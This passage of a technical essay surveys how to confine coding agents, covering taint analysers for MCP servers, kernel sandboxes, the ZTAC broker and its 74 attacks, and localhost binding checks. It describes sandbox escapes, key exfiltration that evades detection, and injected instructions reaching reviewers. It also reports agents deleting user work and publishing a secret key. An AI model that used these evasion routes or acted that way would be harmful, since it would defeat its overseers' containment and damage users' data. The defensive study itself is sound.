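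These results cover false rejections and breakdowns. The experiment did not include attempts to get a harmful action approved, so it gives no estimate of wrong acceptances, which matter more for the file guarantee. Wrong acceptances are a concern because both reviewers receive text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI's reviewer also receives the agent's justification. An injected instruction that steers the agent could reach the reviewer through this material. A reviewer that receives only `python3 summarize.py` also has no more information about the script than a simple rule would.

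### Following data through a tool server

If a command's text isn't enough to judge it by, a verifier can examine the code it runs. Researchers have done this most systematically for MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents. They usually use taint analysis, which traces how data moves through source code without running it.

Suppose Ana installs a server with a tool called read_note, which takes a name, adds it to the path of her notes folder and returns the file's contents.

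1. Mark the argument *name* as tainted, because whoever calls the tool controls it. This is the source.
2. Mark every value computed from it, such as the full path, as tainted too.
3. When the code passes a tainted value to another function, continue inside that function.
4. Report a finding if a tainted value reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file. This is the sink.
5. Drop the finding if a guard on the way makes the value safe, for instance by resolving the path and confirming that it lies in the notes folder.

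The analyser can be treated as a verifier that accepts any server in which it reports no flaws. It is then unsound if it misses a flaw and incomplete if it raises a false alarm.

Even a perfect taint analysis would check only whether the caller can choose which file the server opens, which is a different rule from the file guarantee. If read_note always opened Ana's SSH key, whatever name it received, the analyser would report no flow because the caller would not control the path. A verifier for the file guarantee therefore also has to examine fixed paths. A guard of the right form can also still leave a race between checking a path and using it.

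### MCP-BiFlow

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a taint analyser built for MCP servers. General analysers often fail because they don't recognise which functions an agent can call. Of 100 Python servers inspected by hand, 54 declared their tools in the simplest way, while 32 used custom or mixed arrangements. MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of declaring a tool and 16 ways of passing a call to the function that handles it. It then follows data from the call to sensitive operations. It also follows outside content, such as a web page, to the text that the server returns, since that text may influence what the model does next.

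MCP-BiFlow does most of its analysis with fixed rules. It uses a language model when the rules can't determine whether the caller still controls a value or whether a guard works. In one comparison, confirmed findings fell from 424 to 324 when the model wasn't used to identify sources. But a wrong answer from the model can remove a real flaw from the results.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of the 32 known vulnerabilities the researchers tested it on. MCPScan, the best of four other analysers, found 11, and CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching source code for flaws, found 1 with its default queries. Ten of the 32 concerned file access, including the two flaws in the MCP filesystem server. MCP-BiFlow found nine of those ten and missed one in a framework called Mastra, where the data went through a callback, a function that the code passes to another function. Callbacks are common in JavaScript, so MCP-BiFlow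 could miss flaws in other servers for the same reason.

Every case in this test was vulnerable, so the test measured only missed flaws. An analyser that reported every server would have scored 32 out of 32. The larger study gives some idea of how common false alarms are. Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and reviewed 549 groups of findings by hand. They confirmed 118 of these as vulnerable paths, in 87 servers, and rejected the other 431. In the first round of review, the most common reason for rejection was that the caller didn't control the target of the request.

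The researchers confirmed about one in five candidates. They confirmed only those they were ready to report to the servers' developers, so they caution against treating this ratio as the analyser's precision. It is still a reason to be careful about blocking a server on the analyser's findings alone.

In 111 of the 118 confirmed paths, data reached an operation that executes code. Five others involved database queries and two involved web requests, so none was a plain file-access flaw. This doesn't show that file-access flaws are rare, because the researchers reviewed the highest-risk findings, and code-execution flaws usually rank above file-access flaws. Code that runs under Ana's account can read her files, so the distinction hardly matters for her.

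One example is a server for viewing and editing text. To show the contents of a folder, it inserted the folder's path into a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute. A caller could therefore run other commands by putting them in the path. The usual fix is to list the folder with a library function, or to pass the path as a separate argument that no shell interprets. Until the server's developers make that change, an agent that is allowed to use the viewing tool can run shell commands even if the harness forbids the shell.

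### MCP-in-SoS

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of weaknesses in a smaller sample. They examined 222 Python servers from GitHub, each with more than 100 stars, using CodeQL and Joern, another program for querying source code. On some servers they also ran a Cisco scanner that uses a language model. They found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%). Path traversal, an error that lets a caller direct a file operation outside its intended folder, appeared in 82 servers.

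That would be more than a third of fairly popular servers, but the figure is hard to interpret because Kumar and colleagues give neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate. A language model drafted the 54 Joern queries, and the researchers revised them until they ran without errors and behaved stably across the servers. This shows that the queries run reliably, but not that they detect the intended flaws. The researchers sent the projects' owners reports demonstrating flaws, so some of the findings are presumably real. The 82 servers are best treated as candidates for inspection. The 31 servers with no findings have not been shown to be safe either, since CodeQL detected few of the known flaws in Hou and colleagues' test.

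### What no checker can do

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but it can't eliminate both for all programs. Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never reads a file outside *A*" is such a property.

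A short argument shows why. Suppose a checker always decided correctly whether a program could read outside *A*. Take any program *P* that only calculates and opens no files, and write a program *Q* that runs *P* and then, if *P* ever finishes, opens Ana's SSH key:

> *Q* reads outside *A* if and only if *P* finishes.

The checker's answer about *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. Ana's laptop has a finite amount, so a checker could in principle go through every state the laptop can be in, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

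Despite the theorem, many individual programs are easy to prove safe, and a checker can be sound for all programs if it rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker might accept only those of Ana's scripts that open files by fixed names inside the project, start no other programs and load only libraries it has already analysed. It would accept a summarize.py that opens notes.txt but reject one that works out the file name from today's date, even if every possible name lies in the project. Ana could rewrite that script, but rewriting every library and build tool her project uses would be impractical.

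### Code written after the check

All of these checks examine code as it exists when they run, but a coding agent's main job is to write and change code. A verifier may correctly accept summarize.py, and the agent may later rewrite it. If Ana's allowlist contains `python3 summarize.py`, the entry still matches even though the program has changed. This resembles the check-to-use race in path checking, except that the gap can last for days and the agent can make the change with its ordinary editing tool.

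A harness can detect whether a script has changed since it was checked by storing a cryptographic hash of it, a short value that changes when the contents do, and refusing to run the script if the hash no longer matches. It then has to check every new version, including the dozens that an agent may produce while fixing a single bug. The hash also has to cover the libraries and settings files that the script loads. Even then, an accepted script may generate another program and run it. The checker could prevent this by rejecting every script that can start programs, but that would rule out most test runners and build tools.

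## Enforcing the file boundary with the operating system

A kernel sandbox applies its rules when a program tries to open a file, so it doesn't need to predict which files the program will open. No checker can make that prediction for every program. A program can open a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and by then the path is a definite string. If summarize.py tries to open Ana's tax return, the call fails, whether the path came from the script, a variable or a library.

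A sandbox blocks only the forbidden operation, whereas a static checker rejects the whole program. A script that tries to open the tax return every December therefore works normally for the rest of the year.

Suppose Ana wants the kernel to apply this policy to everything her agent runs:

1. Refuse any file access that the other rules do not allow.
2. Allow reading in /usr, /lib and /home/ana/project.
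3. Allow writing in /home/ana/project.
4. Refuse all access to /home/ana/project/.env.

The main mechanisms on macOS and Linux differ in how well they can express these four lines.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is Apple's sandbox mechanism. The sandbox-exec command runs a program under a profile, which is a list of clauses that allow or deny operations. Each clause names an operation, such as reading a file, and usually a single path, a folder and everything below it, or a pattern. The kernel applies the last clause that matches, so the clause that protects .env has to come after the one that allows the project, or it has no effect.

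Seatbelt checks its rules against the resolved path, so a symbolic link in the project that points to Ana's SSH key doesn't give access to it. Commey notes that a hard link does give access. Apple has deprecated sandbox-exec, but deployed agents still use it on macOS.

### Landlock and mount namespaces on Linux

Landlock lets a Linux program restrict itself without administrator rights. A Landlock rule grants certain kinds of access to a folder and everything below it. The kernel applies the rules when a process opens a file, so handles opened before the rules took effect keep working. A harness should therefore close its handles to private files before it starts a confined program.

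Landlock can express the first three lines of Ana's policy but not the fourth, because it cannot block a file inside a folder it allows. Ana could move .env out of the project, or grant access separately to each of the other files and subfolders. With separate grants, the agent could no longer create files at the top level of the project.

A mount namespace gives a process its own view of the file tree. Bubblewrap, a launcher that Claude Code can use on Linux, builds this view before the command starts. Each rule includes a folder and makes it read-only or writable. If the view omits Ana's letters, the process cannot open them, even through a symbolic link. Bubblewrap can also enforce the fourth line by placing an empty file over .env. To expose different paths later, it has to recreate the sandbox, as does Docker, which runs programs in containers (Zhong et al.). A process under Landlock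 can add restrictions while it runs but cannot remove any.

Under all three mechanisms, a child process inherits its parent's limits. If the harness starts the shell in a sandbox, the same rules apply to the build tool the shell starts and to any script the build tool runs. The sandbox therefore covers file access by child processes that request checks miss.

Programs that were already running outside the sandbox don't inherit its restrictions. Docker, for example, has a background service that has wide powers over the machine and accepts requests through a local socket. A confined command that can reach this socket can use the service to open files the sandbox would otherwise block. Commey lists a published incident of this kind that affected Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The fix is to block such sockets as well as files.

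### Checking the policy instead of the program

A static check is still useful here, but it now has an easier job. It has to determine whether four lines of policy match what Ana intended, not what summarize.py might do. Let *S* be the set of paths that the policy allows the agent's processes to read, and *P* the set of paths in the permitted area:

> The policy is safe if every path in *S* is also in *P*.

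For rules that name whole folders, the checker resolves each folder and tests whether it lies in the permitted area. Patterns with wildcards are harder, but they describe regular languages, and a known procedure always determines whether one regular language contains another. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the check examines a list of patterns, not a program's behaviour. The check can therefore be both sound and complete about paths. It can't detect hard links, because they are recorded on the disk and don't appear in the patterns.

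The checker has to examine the rules that the kernel will receive, since a harness may generate them from a settings file and mistranslate it. It also needs the definition of *P* from a separate source. If Ana forgets that .env holds a password and leaves out the fourth line, the kernel will enforce a policy that exposes the password.

### What four products allow by default

Coding agents usually apply one set of limits to their built-in file tools and a separate sandbox to shell commands. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of several products. In all four products below, the file tools can read files inside the project without the user's approval.

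| Product | File tools: reads outside the project | File tools: writes outside the project | File tools: writes inside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask the user | Ask the user | Ask the user | Off until the user enables it (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | Ask the user | Refused | Allowed | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| Gemini CLI | Refused | Refused | Ask the user | Off until the user enables it (Docker) |
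| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | On, with fallback (Landlock) |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without the sandbox. The user then has to judge the command by its text, which is difficult.

These defaults may have changed since Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude Code 2.1.45, as Wiz's July 2026 report mentions version 2.1.173. The comparison also doesn't list the paths that each shell sandbox lets a command read. Those paths matter most for Ana's file guarantee, because a sandbox can block every write outside the project and still allow reads from the whole disk.

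Commey built a test sandbox of this type, modelled on those of deployed agents. Programs could read and execute anything, but they could write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access. Under these limits, a Python script read an SSH key outside the project. A key read this way could still leave the machine, because the harness passes the script's output to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Commey did not test the deployed agents themselves, so his result doesn't show that any particular one allows such reads. But a user shouldn't assume that a sandbox restricts reading unless its documentation or a test confirms it.

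Strict limits on reading can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' trials, Gemini CLI completed only 55% of simple tasks on files outside the project, mostly because its file policy refused access, while Claude Code completed 97%.

### ZTAC

In most of these designs, the sandbox confines the commands the agent starts but not the harness. Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), the prototype whose path check appeared earlier, confines both. Commey published it in October 2026.

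The agent process runs in a Seatbelt sandbox called a cell. It can load its own program, read its signing key and connect to one local socket, but it can't open the files in its own project. At the other end of the socket is the broker, a trusted program that does everything on the agent's behalf. The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. Authenticate the request by its signature, and reject it if it is a copy of an earlier one.
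2. Resolve the names in the request to a particular file, program or network address.
3. Apply the policy to that object, not to the name in the request.
4. Hold the request for a person to review if the policy requires approval.
5. Carry out the request, after checking that it still refers to the same object.
6. Record the result in a signed log.

If the agent asks for config.txt and that file is a link to .env, the reviewer sees a request to read .env. This fixes the error Wiz found in several assistants' prompts. An approval covers one use of that file and expires after ten minutes.

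The default policy has 26 path rules. Reading a likely password or key file requires approval, as does writing certain files that other programs later run. Programs the broker starts, such as a Python script, can open files without sending it a request, so the broker translates the same path rules into a Seatbelt profile for each program. The broker uses the first rule that matches and Seatbelt uses the last, so the translation reverses the order of the rules.

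A running program can't wait for a reviewer, so the profile denies whatever the broker would hold for approval. The profile also stops programs from renaming a protected file, which would give it a name that no rule matches. Before starting any program, the broker searches the project for files with more than one hard link and refuses to continue if it finds one.

Commey tested the translation on 52 combinations of path and access. All gave the results he had specified in advance, including three where he meant the broker and the sandbox to differ. The tests are good evidence for those 52 cases, but a containment check could have covered all paths.

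### The 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks and ran them against several designs. He judged each attack by its effects, such as whether a secret reached the attacker or a file outside the project changed. With no defence, all 74 succeeded. The first comparison design was an allowlist that checked the text of paths, commands and host names. The second added the command sandbox that restricts writing but not reading.

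| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
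| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

In the file-system row, the command sandbox stopped four attacks that the allowlist had missed, all of which would have made git run a command planted in the project's settings. The seven attacks it didn't stop went through the harness's own file tool, which was outside the sandbox. Three followed symbolic links out of the project, and four read the project's .env file, either directly or under another name. ZTAC blocked the three symbolic-link attacks and held the four .env reads and one of the git attacks for review.

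Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent an access key to a permitted network address. One encoded the key and the other split it in two, so the broker's search for known key formats found nothing.

Commey also tested the broker without the cell around the agent process. All ten direct attacks succeeded because the agent could open files and network connections itself. Without the cell, the broker fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, and so does a harness that sandboxes only its shell commands.

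The totals make the simpler designs look somewhat worse as file boundaries than they are, because eleven of the attacks forged requests or misused approvals, which those designs had no defence against. Without those eleven, the allowlist still failed to stop 55 of 63 attacks, and the command sandbox 45. A more serious limitation is that one author wrote the prototype, the attacks and the comparison designs. He tested them on macOS with one small Python project, using scripted requests instead of an existing agent. He did not try to break Seatbelt itself, and he reports that he kept finding new ways to disguise a file as he extended the suite.

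### Eight flaws in ZTAC's own code

While building the suite and reviewing his code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. He fixed all of them before the final tests.

| Flaw | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Approved link | The approval covered the request's text, so the link could point to another file by the time of the read | Tie the approval to the resolved file |
| Approved commit | The agent could add other changes between the approval and the commit | Tie the approval to the repository's state |
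| Folder swap | The read refused a link only in the last part of the path | Open the path one component at a time |
| Folder rename | The sandbox protected files in a sensitive folder but not the folder's name | Protect the name as well |
| Letter case | A new file's name could differ from a rule only in capitalization | Ignore case when matching rules |
| Broken comparison | A setting meant to disable outside programs made git try to run an empty command | Use a command-line option instead |
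| File name in a profile | The broker copied a file name into a Seatbelt profile without escaping it, so the name could act as a rule | Escape every name |
| Hard links | The broker held reads of files with several names, but the program sandbox matched only one name | Refuse to start programs while such files exist |

In every case except the broken comparison, a check approved a name that later led to something else. ZTAC's whole purpose is to prevent such errors, yet its author made seven of them.

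ZTAC has two defences against the folder swap: the component-by-component walk and a ban on starting further processes, which prevents a script from leaving a background process behind. Either one was enough to stop the swap, which always worked with neither in place but failed in all ten trials of each configuration that kept at least one.

### What the restrictions cost

Such strict confinement interferes with ordinary work. Commey tried 46 harmless operations, and ZTAC completed 43 with 8 approval prompts. It blocked attempts to start one program from another, create a virtual environment (a private Python installation for one project) and read .env through Python. It completed only four of seven longer workflows. The failures were a build that needed further processes, a virtual environment setup, and a form of git commit that ZTAC doesn't support. Both comparison designs completed everything.

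The ban on starting processes is the most serious of these limits, since most build tools need to start them. Commey suggests allowing child processes where the system can guarantee that they all end when the request does. Linux has a mechanism for this, but he hasn't built a Linux version, and Landlock's lack of exceptions would make one difficult.

The delays are small by comparison. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker writes to disk to prevent repeated requests. ZTAC adds between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds to starting a program, with Python at the upper end. A user waiting several seconds for a model's reply would hardly notice these delays. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a slow program holds up every other agent that shares it.

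### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that leaves as much as possible to fixed kernel rules. The kernel feature Landlock limits which folders a program can read and write. Another kernel feature, seccomp, blocks some system calls and pauses others for a supervisor program, which makes the decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the arguments one program passes when it starts another.

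Asking a supervisor to approve system calls can create another check-to-use race. A call's arguments are often in the program's own memory, so another thread can change them after the supervisor reads them and before the kernel reads them again. Sandlock avoids this for file paths by leaving them to Landlock. When its supervisor has to inspect a new program's arguments, it first freezes every task that could alter them, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them all.

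Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start the same command. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave sandboxing off, at least on Linux. Python, Node and the build tool make ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

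The evidence on security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten gave the right result. The checks confirm that the rules take effect in ordinary use, but they did not include deliberate attempts to get around the rules. Sandlock does handle one common failure well. If the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, Sandlock refuses to run rather than continuing with weaker protection.

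### Letting a model decide each access

Fixed rules require someone to know in advance which files a task will need. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tries to avoid this by asking a language model about individual accesses. When the kernel pauses a system call, AgentBouncer first checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions and its own earlier decisions. If neither covers the access, it gives the model the user's task, the current tool call and the requested access. The model judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe.

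The test of AgentBouncer used 85 harmful goals, each pursued in four ways, including injected instructions and tools with hidden functions. Of the 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded without a defence and 10.59% succeeded with AgentBouncer. When there was no attack, the agent solved about as many programming tasks with AgentBouncer as without it. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. It cost only $0.0036 more, because only 7.8 of some 28,000 decisions per task went to the model.

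When the researchers removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks instead of 72.94%. They take this as evidence that fixed policies don't suit open-ended work. The comparison is rather harsh on fixed policies, though, because the profile didn't allow the agent to write to its own project. Ana's policy allows this, so it would probably block far less.

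AgentBouncer is also poorly suited to guaranteeing that an agent stays inside its permitted files. Most of the 36 successful attacks used steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere, but for Ana that read already breaks the rule. In one case, the model approved a harmless read but extended the approval to the whole /sys folder, which let a malicious tool read another file there. A model's judgment is more useful as an extra check inside a fixed boundary, where a mistake can't expose the rest of the disk.

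### Harm inside the permitted area

Even a perfect file boundary doesn't protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues found that the harm stayed inside the project in most cases where they could determine its scope. Agents replaced working code with empty stubs or deleted work the user had not saved elsewhere. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. It stores the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and it takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. Reads can't be undone, so when a program tries to open a file that requires permission, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the actual path. A user can judge a request to read ~/.ssh/id_rsa much more easily than a request to run a build command.

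The researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. On its own, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, by stopping to ask the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained separate from the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. The experiment didn't test whether users would. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with almost the same success rate.

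### Leaks from permitted steps

Two permitted actions can also cause harm together. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. If the settings file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key. The paper reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku did this. The sandbox's rules may permit both the copying and the publishing.

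One study compared several defences by replaying recorded sessions from three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In the GitHub scenario, a fixed sandbox around the whole tool server let the agent publish in both versions. The sandbox could have stopped the leak in the harmful version by blocking the network, but that would also have stopped the agent from publishing the harmless project.

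The paper's own design sets a new policy for each tool call. A static analysis first finds which effects a tool can have, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer then wraps those operations in small sandboxes, and the analysis confirms that none was left unwrapped. When the project contains a key, the policy for the publishing step can hide the settings file or block the network. The design gave the right result in all six cases.

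Six replayed sessions are a very small test. The prototype also assumes that something else supplies the right policy for each call, which is arguably the hardest part of the problem. Wang and Zheng suggest an arrangement that needs less judgment, in which the step that can read private data has no network access and a separate step uses the network without ever receiving that data. Publishing a project is harder to split this way because the step that uses the network has to read the project.

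### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

The agent can also write a file that another program runs after the session. Code editors may run tasks listed in a project's settings when the user opens the folder. Git can run commands named in a repository's configuration, and an editor may start the Python program it finds in a virtual environment. Because the agent didn't start these programs, they don't inherit its sandbox and they run with Ana's full permissions.

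Commey cites seven sandbox escapes published by Pillar Security. Most of them left the sandbox intact and wrote a file in the project for another tool to run. In his own suite, all eight attacks of this type succeeded against the command sandbox.

If Ana's editor runs a task that the agent wrote, that task can copy her SSH key into the project, where the agent may read it in its next session. The file guarantee, read literally, still holds, because it covers only the agent and the processes it starts. So besides limiting what the agent can read, the policy has to restrict the agent's ability to create or change files that other programs will run.

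ZTAC's rules do this for the cases Commey knew about. He found that the rules have to look for the files that make a folder special, not just for the folder's usual name, because Git, for instance, treats any folder with the right contents as a repository. ZTAC blocked three of the eight attacks and held the other five for review, but someone has to update its list of files whenever another tool introduces a file that the tool runs automatically.

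Some files can't go on such a list because changing them is the agent's job. If Ana asks for a new test, the agent has to write code that she will later run, perhaps in a terminal outside any sandbox. She can read the change first, or run the tests in a sandbox with the same limits as the agent's.

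## Confirming that an interface listens only on localhost

The address to which the harness binds its server on port 8080 mostly determines who can open the web page where Ana types her instructions. The file rules don't affect this. Checking that one address is often easier than checking every file access, but the address may come from a setting or a library's default. Even a correct address doesn't help if another program passes outside traffic on to the server.

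### What happens when a service binds

To prepare for connections, a server requests an IPv4 or IPv6 socket from the kernel, binds it, and calls listen. The kernel then accepts connections for the server.

Ana's laptop has loopback addresses and an address on the wireless network, such as 192.168.1.20. When a connection request arrives, the kernel compares its destination address and port with those of the listening sockets. A socket on 127.0.0.1 doesn't match a request for 192.168.1.20, so the kernel refuses the connection. A socket on 0.0.0.0 matches a request for any of the laptop's IPv4 addresses. Binding to loopback therefore blocks connections from other machines, but a web page open in Ana's own browser may still be able to connect.

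According to *ip(7)*, the Linux man-pages entry for IPv4, every address from 127.0.0.1 to 127.255.255.254 is a loopback address. A check that accepts only 127.0.0.1 therefore rejects some harmless settings. A less obvious way to expose a service is to call listen on a socket that was never bound. According to the same page, the kernel then gives the socket the wildcard address and a random free port.

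A server listening on the IPv6 wildcard address, ::, normally accepts IPv4 connections too, because the option that restricts a socket to IPv6 traffic, described in Linux man-pages' *IPV6_V6ONLY(2const)* (2026), is off by default. A check that searches only for 0.0.0.0 misses such a server.

### Seven values for port 8080

Two widely used scanners, the open-source Bandit and GitHub's CodeQL, have rules for Python code that binds to all network interfaces. Bandit's rule, described in *B104*, searches for the text "0.0.0.0". CodeQL's rule examines the addresses that programs pass to bind calls, and GitHub's *Binding a socket to all network interfaces* lists two wildcard forms, 0.0.0.0 and the empty string.

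The table shows what each value would do on Ana's laptop if the harness were a Python program running directly on Linux.

| Value | Where port 8080 accepts connections | B104 | CodeQL's rule | What a source-code rule can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | This laptop only, over IPv4 | No report | No report | This bind call is safe |
| ::1 | This laptop only, over IPv6 | No report | No report | This bind call is safe |
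| localhost | Normally this laptop only, over IPv4 or IPv6 | No report | No report | Safe if the name resolves to a loopback address at run time |
| 0.0.0.0 | Every IPv4 interface | Report | Report | Unsafe, unless the program runs in its own network environment |
| :: | Every interface, normally over both IPv6 and IPv4 | No report | Not among the documented values | Unsafe, with the same exception |
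| Empty string | Every IPv4 interface | No report | Report | Unsafe, with the same exception |
| Environment variable | Depends on the variable when the program starts | Report only if the code contains "0.0.0.0", for example as a default | May report a wildcard default if it can trace it | Nothing certain about the address |

The system usually looks up the name "localhost" in a local file. An administrator can change that file, so source code alone can't prove that the name resolves to a loopback address. Some servers open a socket for only the first address the lookup returns, and others open one for each address.

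An empty host string is easy to overlook because it looks like a missing value. *socket*, the documentation for Python's networking library, says it stands for the IPv4 wildcard. Other languages have similar conventions. Vulners, a search service for security flaws, lists a 2026 flaw in gopls, a program that helps code editors understand the Go language. If a user gave gopls the address ":8080", with no host before the colon, it listened on 0.0.0.0. Another entry concerns the web server Algernon, whose default host was an empty string on Linux and macOS.

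### Rules that look for the wrong property

Both scanners look for wildcard addresses, but Ana needs to know whether an address is loopback. GitHub's documentation labels a bind to 84.68.10.12 "secure" because it uses one dedicated interface, but that address is public, so a server bound to it may accept connections from the whole internet. Bandit's example includes a bind to 192.168.0.1, a local network address, and the scanner reports only the wildcard on the line above. These rules suit a company that wants to keep a server off the wrong network, but code can pass them and still violate Ana's network guarantee.

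The rules also differ on what counts as a wildcard. Code Pathfinder's *Socket Bound to All Interfaces (0.0.0.0)* covers 0.0.0.0 and ::, while Precli's *socket unrestricted bind* also flags an empty string. One scanner can therefore report no problems in code that another would flag.

B104 can also raise false alarms because it searches for text. For example, it can report a program that mentions 0.0.0.0 only in a list of addresses to reject. Bandit gives the rule medium confidence, which seems reasonable.

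A harder problem is to follow an address from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. A GitHub user, 9iang22, in *False negatives of Python rule BindToAllInterfaces*, described several cases that CodeQL's rule missed:

- The program stored 0.0.0.0 in an attribute of an object and passed that attribute to bind later.
- The program read the address from an environment variable and used 0.0.0.0 if the variable was missing.
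- The program used the networking library gevent instead of Python's own.
- The program called a web framework, which bound the socket internally.

B104's cruder search should catch all four because each program contains the text "0.0.0.0". GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.3 (2026-04-30)* (2026) announced that the CodeQL rule now traces data across the whole program and recognises gevent. It doesn't mention web frameworks, which many agent interfaces use.

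Some scanners' advice makes the address harder to check. A warning message from Semgrep, another scanner, suggests getting the correct address from an environment variable or configuration file, and Bearer's *Permissive server network interface configuration* recommends something similar. This can be good practice because it lets the operator choose the address, but a developer can also silence the warning by moving 0.0.0.0 into a settings file that the scanner doesn't read.

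Rules that scan source code can still find real exposure. *dbt allows Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address via socketsocket* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2024) quotes a researcher who used static analysis and read the code to find an empty-string bind in dbt, a data transformation tool.

A sound rule for Ana would accept only what it could prove:

A program should pass the check only if every address it can pass to `bind` is a loopback address and it cannot call `listen` on an unbound socket.

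This rule rejects any program that takes its address from an environment variable, including harmless ones. The harness's developers can fix this by making the program check the address itself. It resolves the value to numeric addresses, refuses any that are not loopback, and binds to the checked addresses instead of resolving the name again. A source rule then only has to confirm that this check comes before every bind.

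A server may receive a socket that another program opened. On Linux, for example, the service manager systemd can bind a socket and pass it to a server when the server starts. The server's source code then contains no bind call to examine, so the server should get the socket's local address from the kernel before using the socket.

### OpenClaw's mistaken loopback test

A program's own loopback check can also be wrong. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Chrome extension relay binds publicly due to wildcard treated as loopback* (2026) describes such a flaw in the part of the agent OpenClaw that relays traffic for a Chrome extension. The relay checked whether the host in its configured web address was loopback. It wrongly counted the wildcard addresses 0.0.0.0 and :: as loopback, so configuring either one could make the relay listen on every interface.

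The advisory doesn't explain why the test included those addresses. One plausible reason is that on Linux, a client that connects to 0.0.0.0 reaches its own machine, so treating the address as local is harmless for a client. But a server that binds to 0.0.0.0 listens on every network interface. A program can avoid this kind of error by using separate tests for addresses it connects to and addresses it binds to, with the second test accepting only loopback addresses.

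The flaw affected OpenClaw from version 2026.1.14-1 until version 2026.2.12 fixed it, and the advisory rates its severity 6.5 out of 10. The relay was a separate server from the gateway, which serves OpenClaw's control page, so confirming that the control page listened only on loopback would not have detected the flaw. A scanner that searches for a wildcard written into the source code would also have missed it, because the wildcard came from a setting.

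Fallbacks can cause a similar problem. *Network Security*, part of a guide to OpenClaw's security model, lists the addresses the gateway tries in each bind mode. The "auto" mode tries 127.0.0.1 and then 0.0.0.0. The "tailnet" mode tries the machine's address on Tailscale, a private network that links a user's devices, before trying the same two addresses. Either mode should rarely reach 0.0.0.0, because 127.0.0.1 is almost always available, but if it does, the gateway listens on every network interface instead of failing to start. The "loopback" mode is safer because the gateway won't start if the final address is not loopback.

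### Containers that need the wildcard

A wildcard address in the source code is sometimes necessary. Suppose Ana runs her agent in a Docker container. The container normally has its own network namespace, with separate interfaces, addresses and ports, so its 127.0.0.1 is not the laptop's. Docker delivers outside connections to the container's virtual network interface, so Ana's browser can't reach a server that binds to 127.0.0.1 inside the container. The server has to bind to the virtual interface's address or, more simply, to 0.0.0.0.

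Docker's publishing setting then determines who can connect. `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:8080` publishes the container's port only on the laptop's loopback address, while `-p 8080:8080` publishes it on all of the laptop's addresses. The source code is the same in both cases, so a rule that examines only the source must accept both or reject both.

Even the first arrangement breaks the network guarantee if the guarantee is read literally, because the socket inside the container has a wildcard address. For containers, the guarantee has to apply to the address where the laptop accepts connections. A verifier should check the publishing setting and confirm that the container has its own network namespace, because Docker can also run a container in the laptop's namespace.

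Publishing a port on loopback doesn't completely isolate the server. Other containers on the same Docker network can usually still connect to it directly. Before Docker version 28, machines on the same local network segment could also reach ports published on loopback.

### Tunnels and reverse proxies

A service that binds to 127.0.0.1 can also be exposed to the internet through a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests and forwards them to another server. If Ana runs one that listens on every interface and forwards requests to 127.0.0.1:8080, strangers can reach her agent through it. The agent's socket still has a loopback address, so checking the agent's source code or settings won't reveal the problem.

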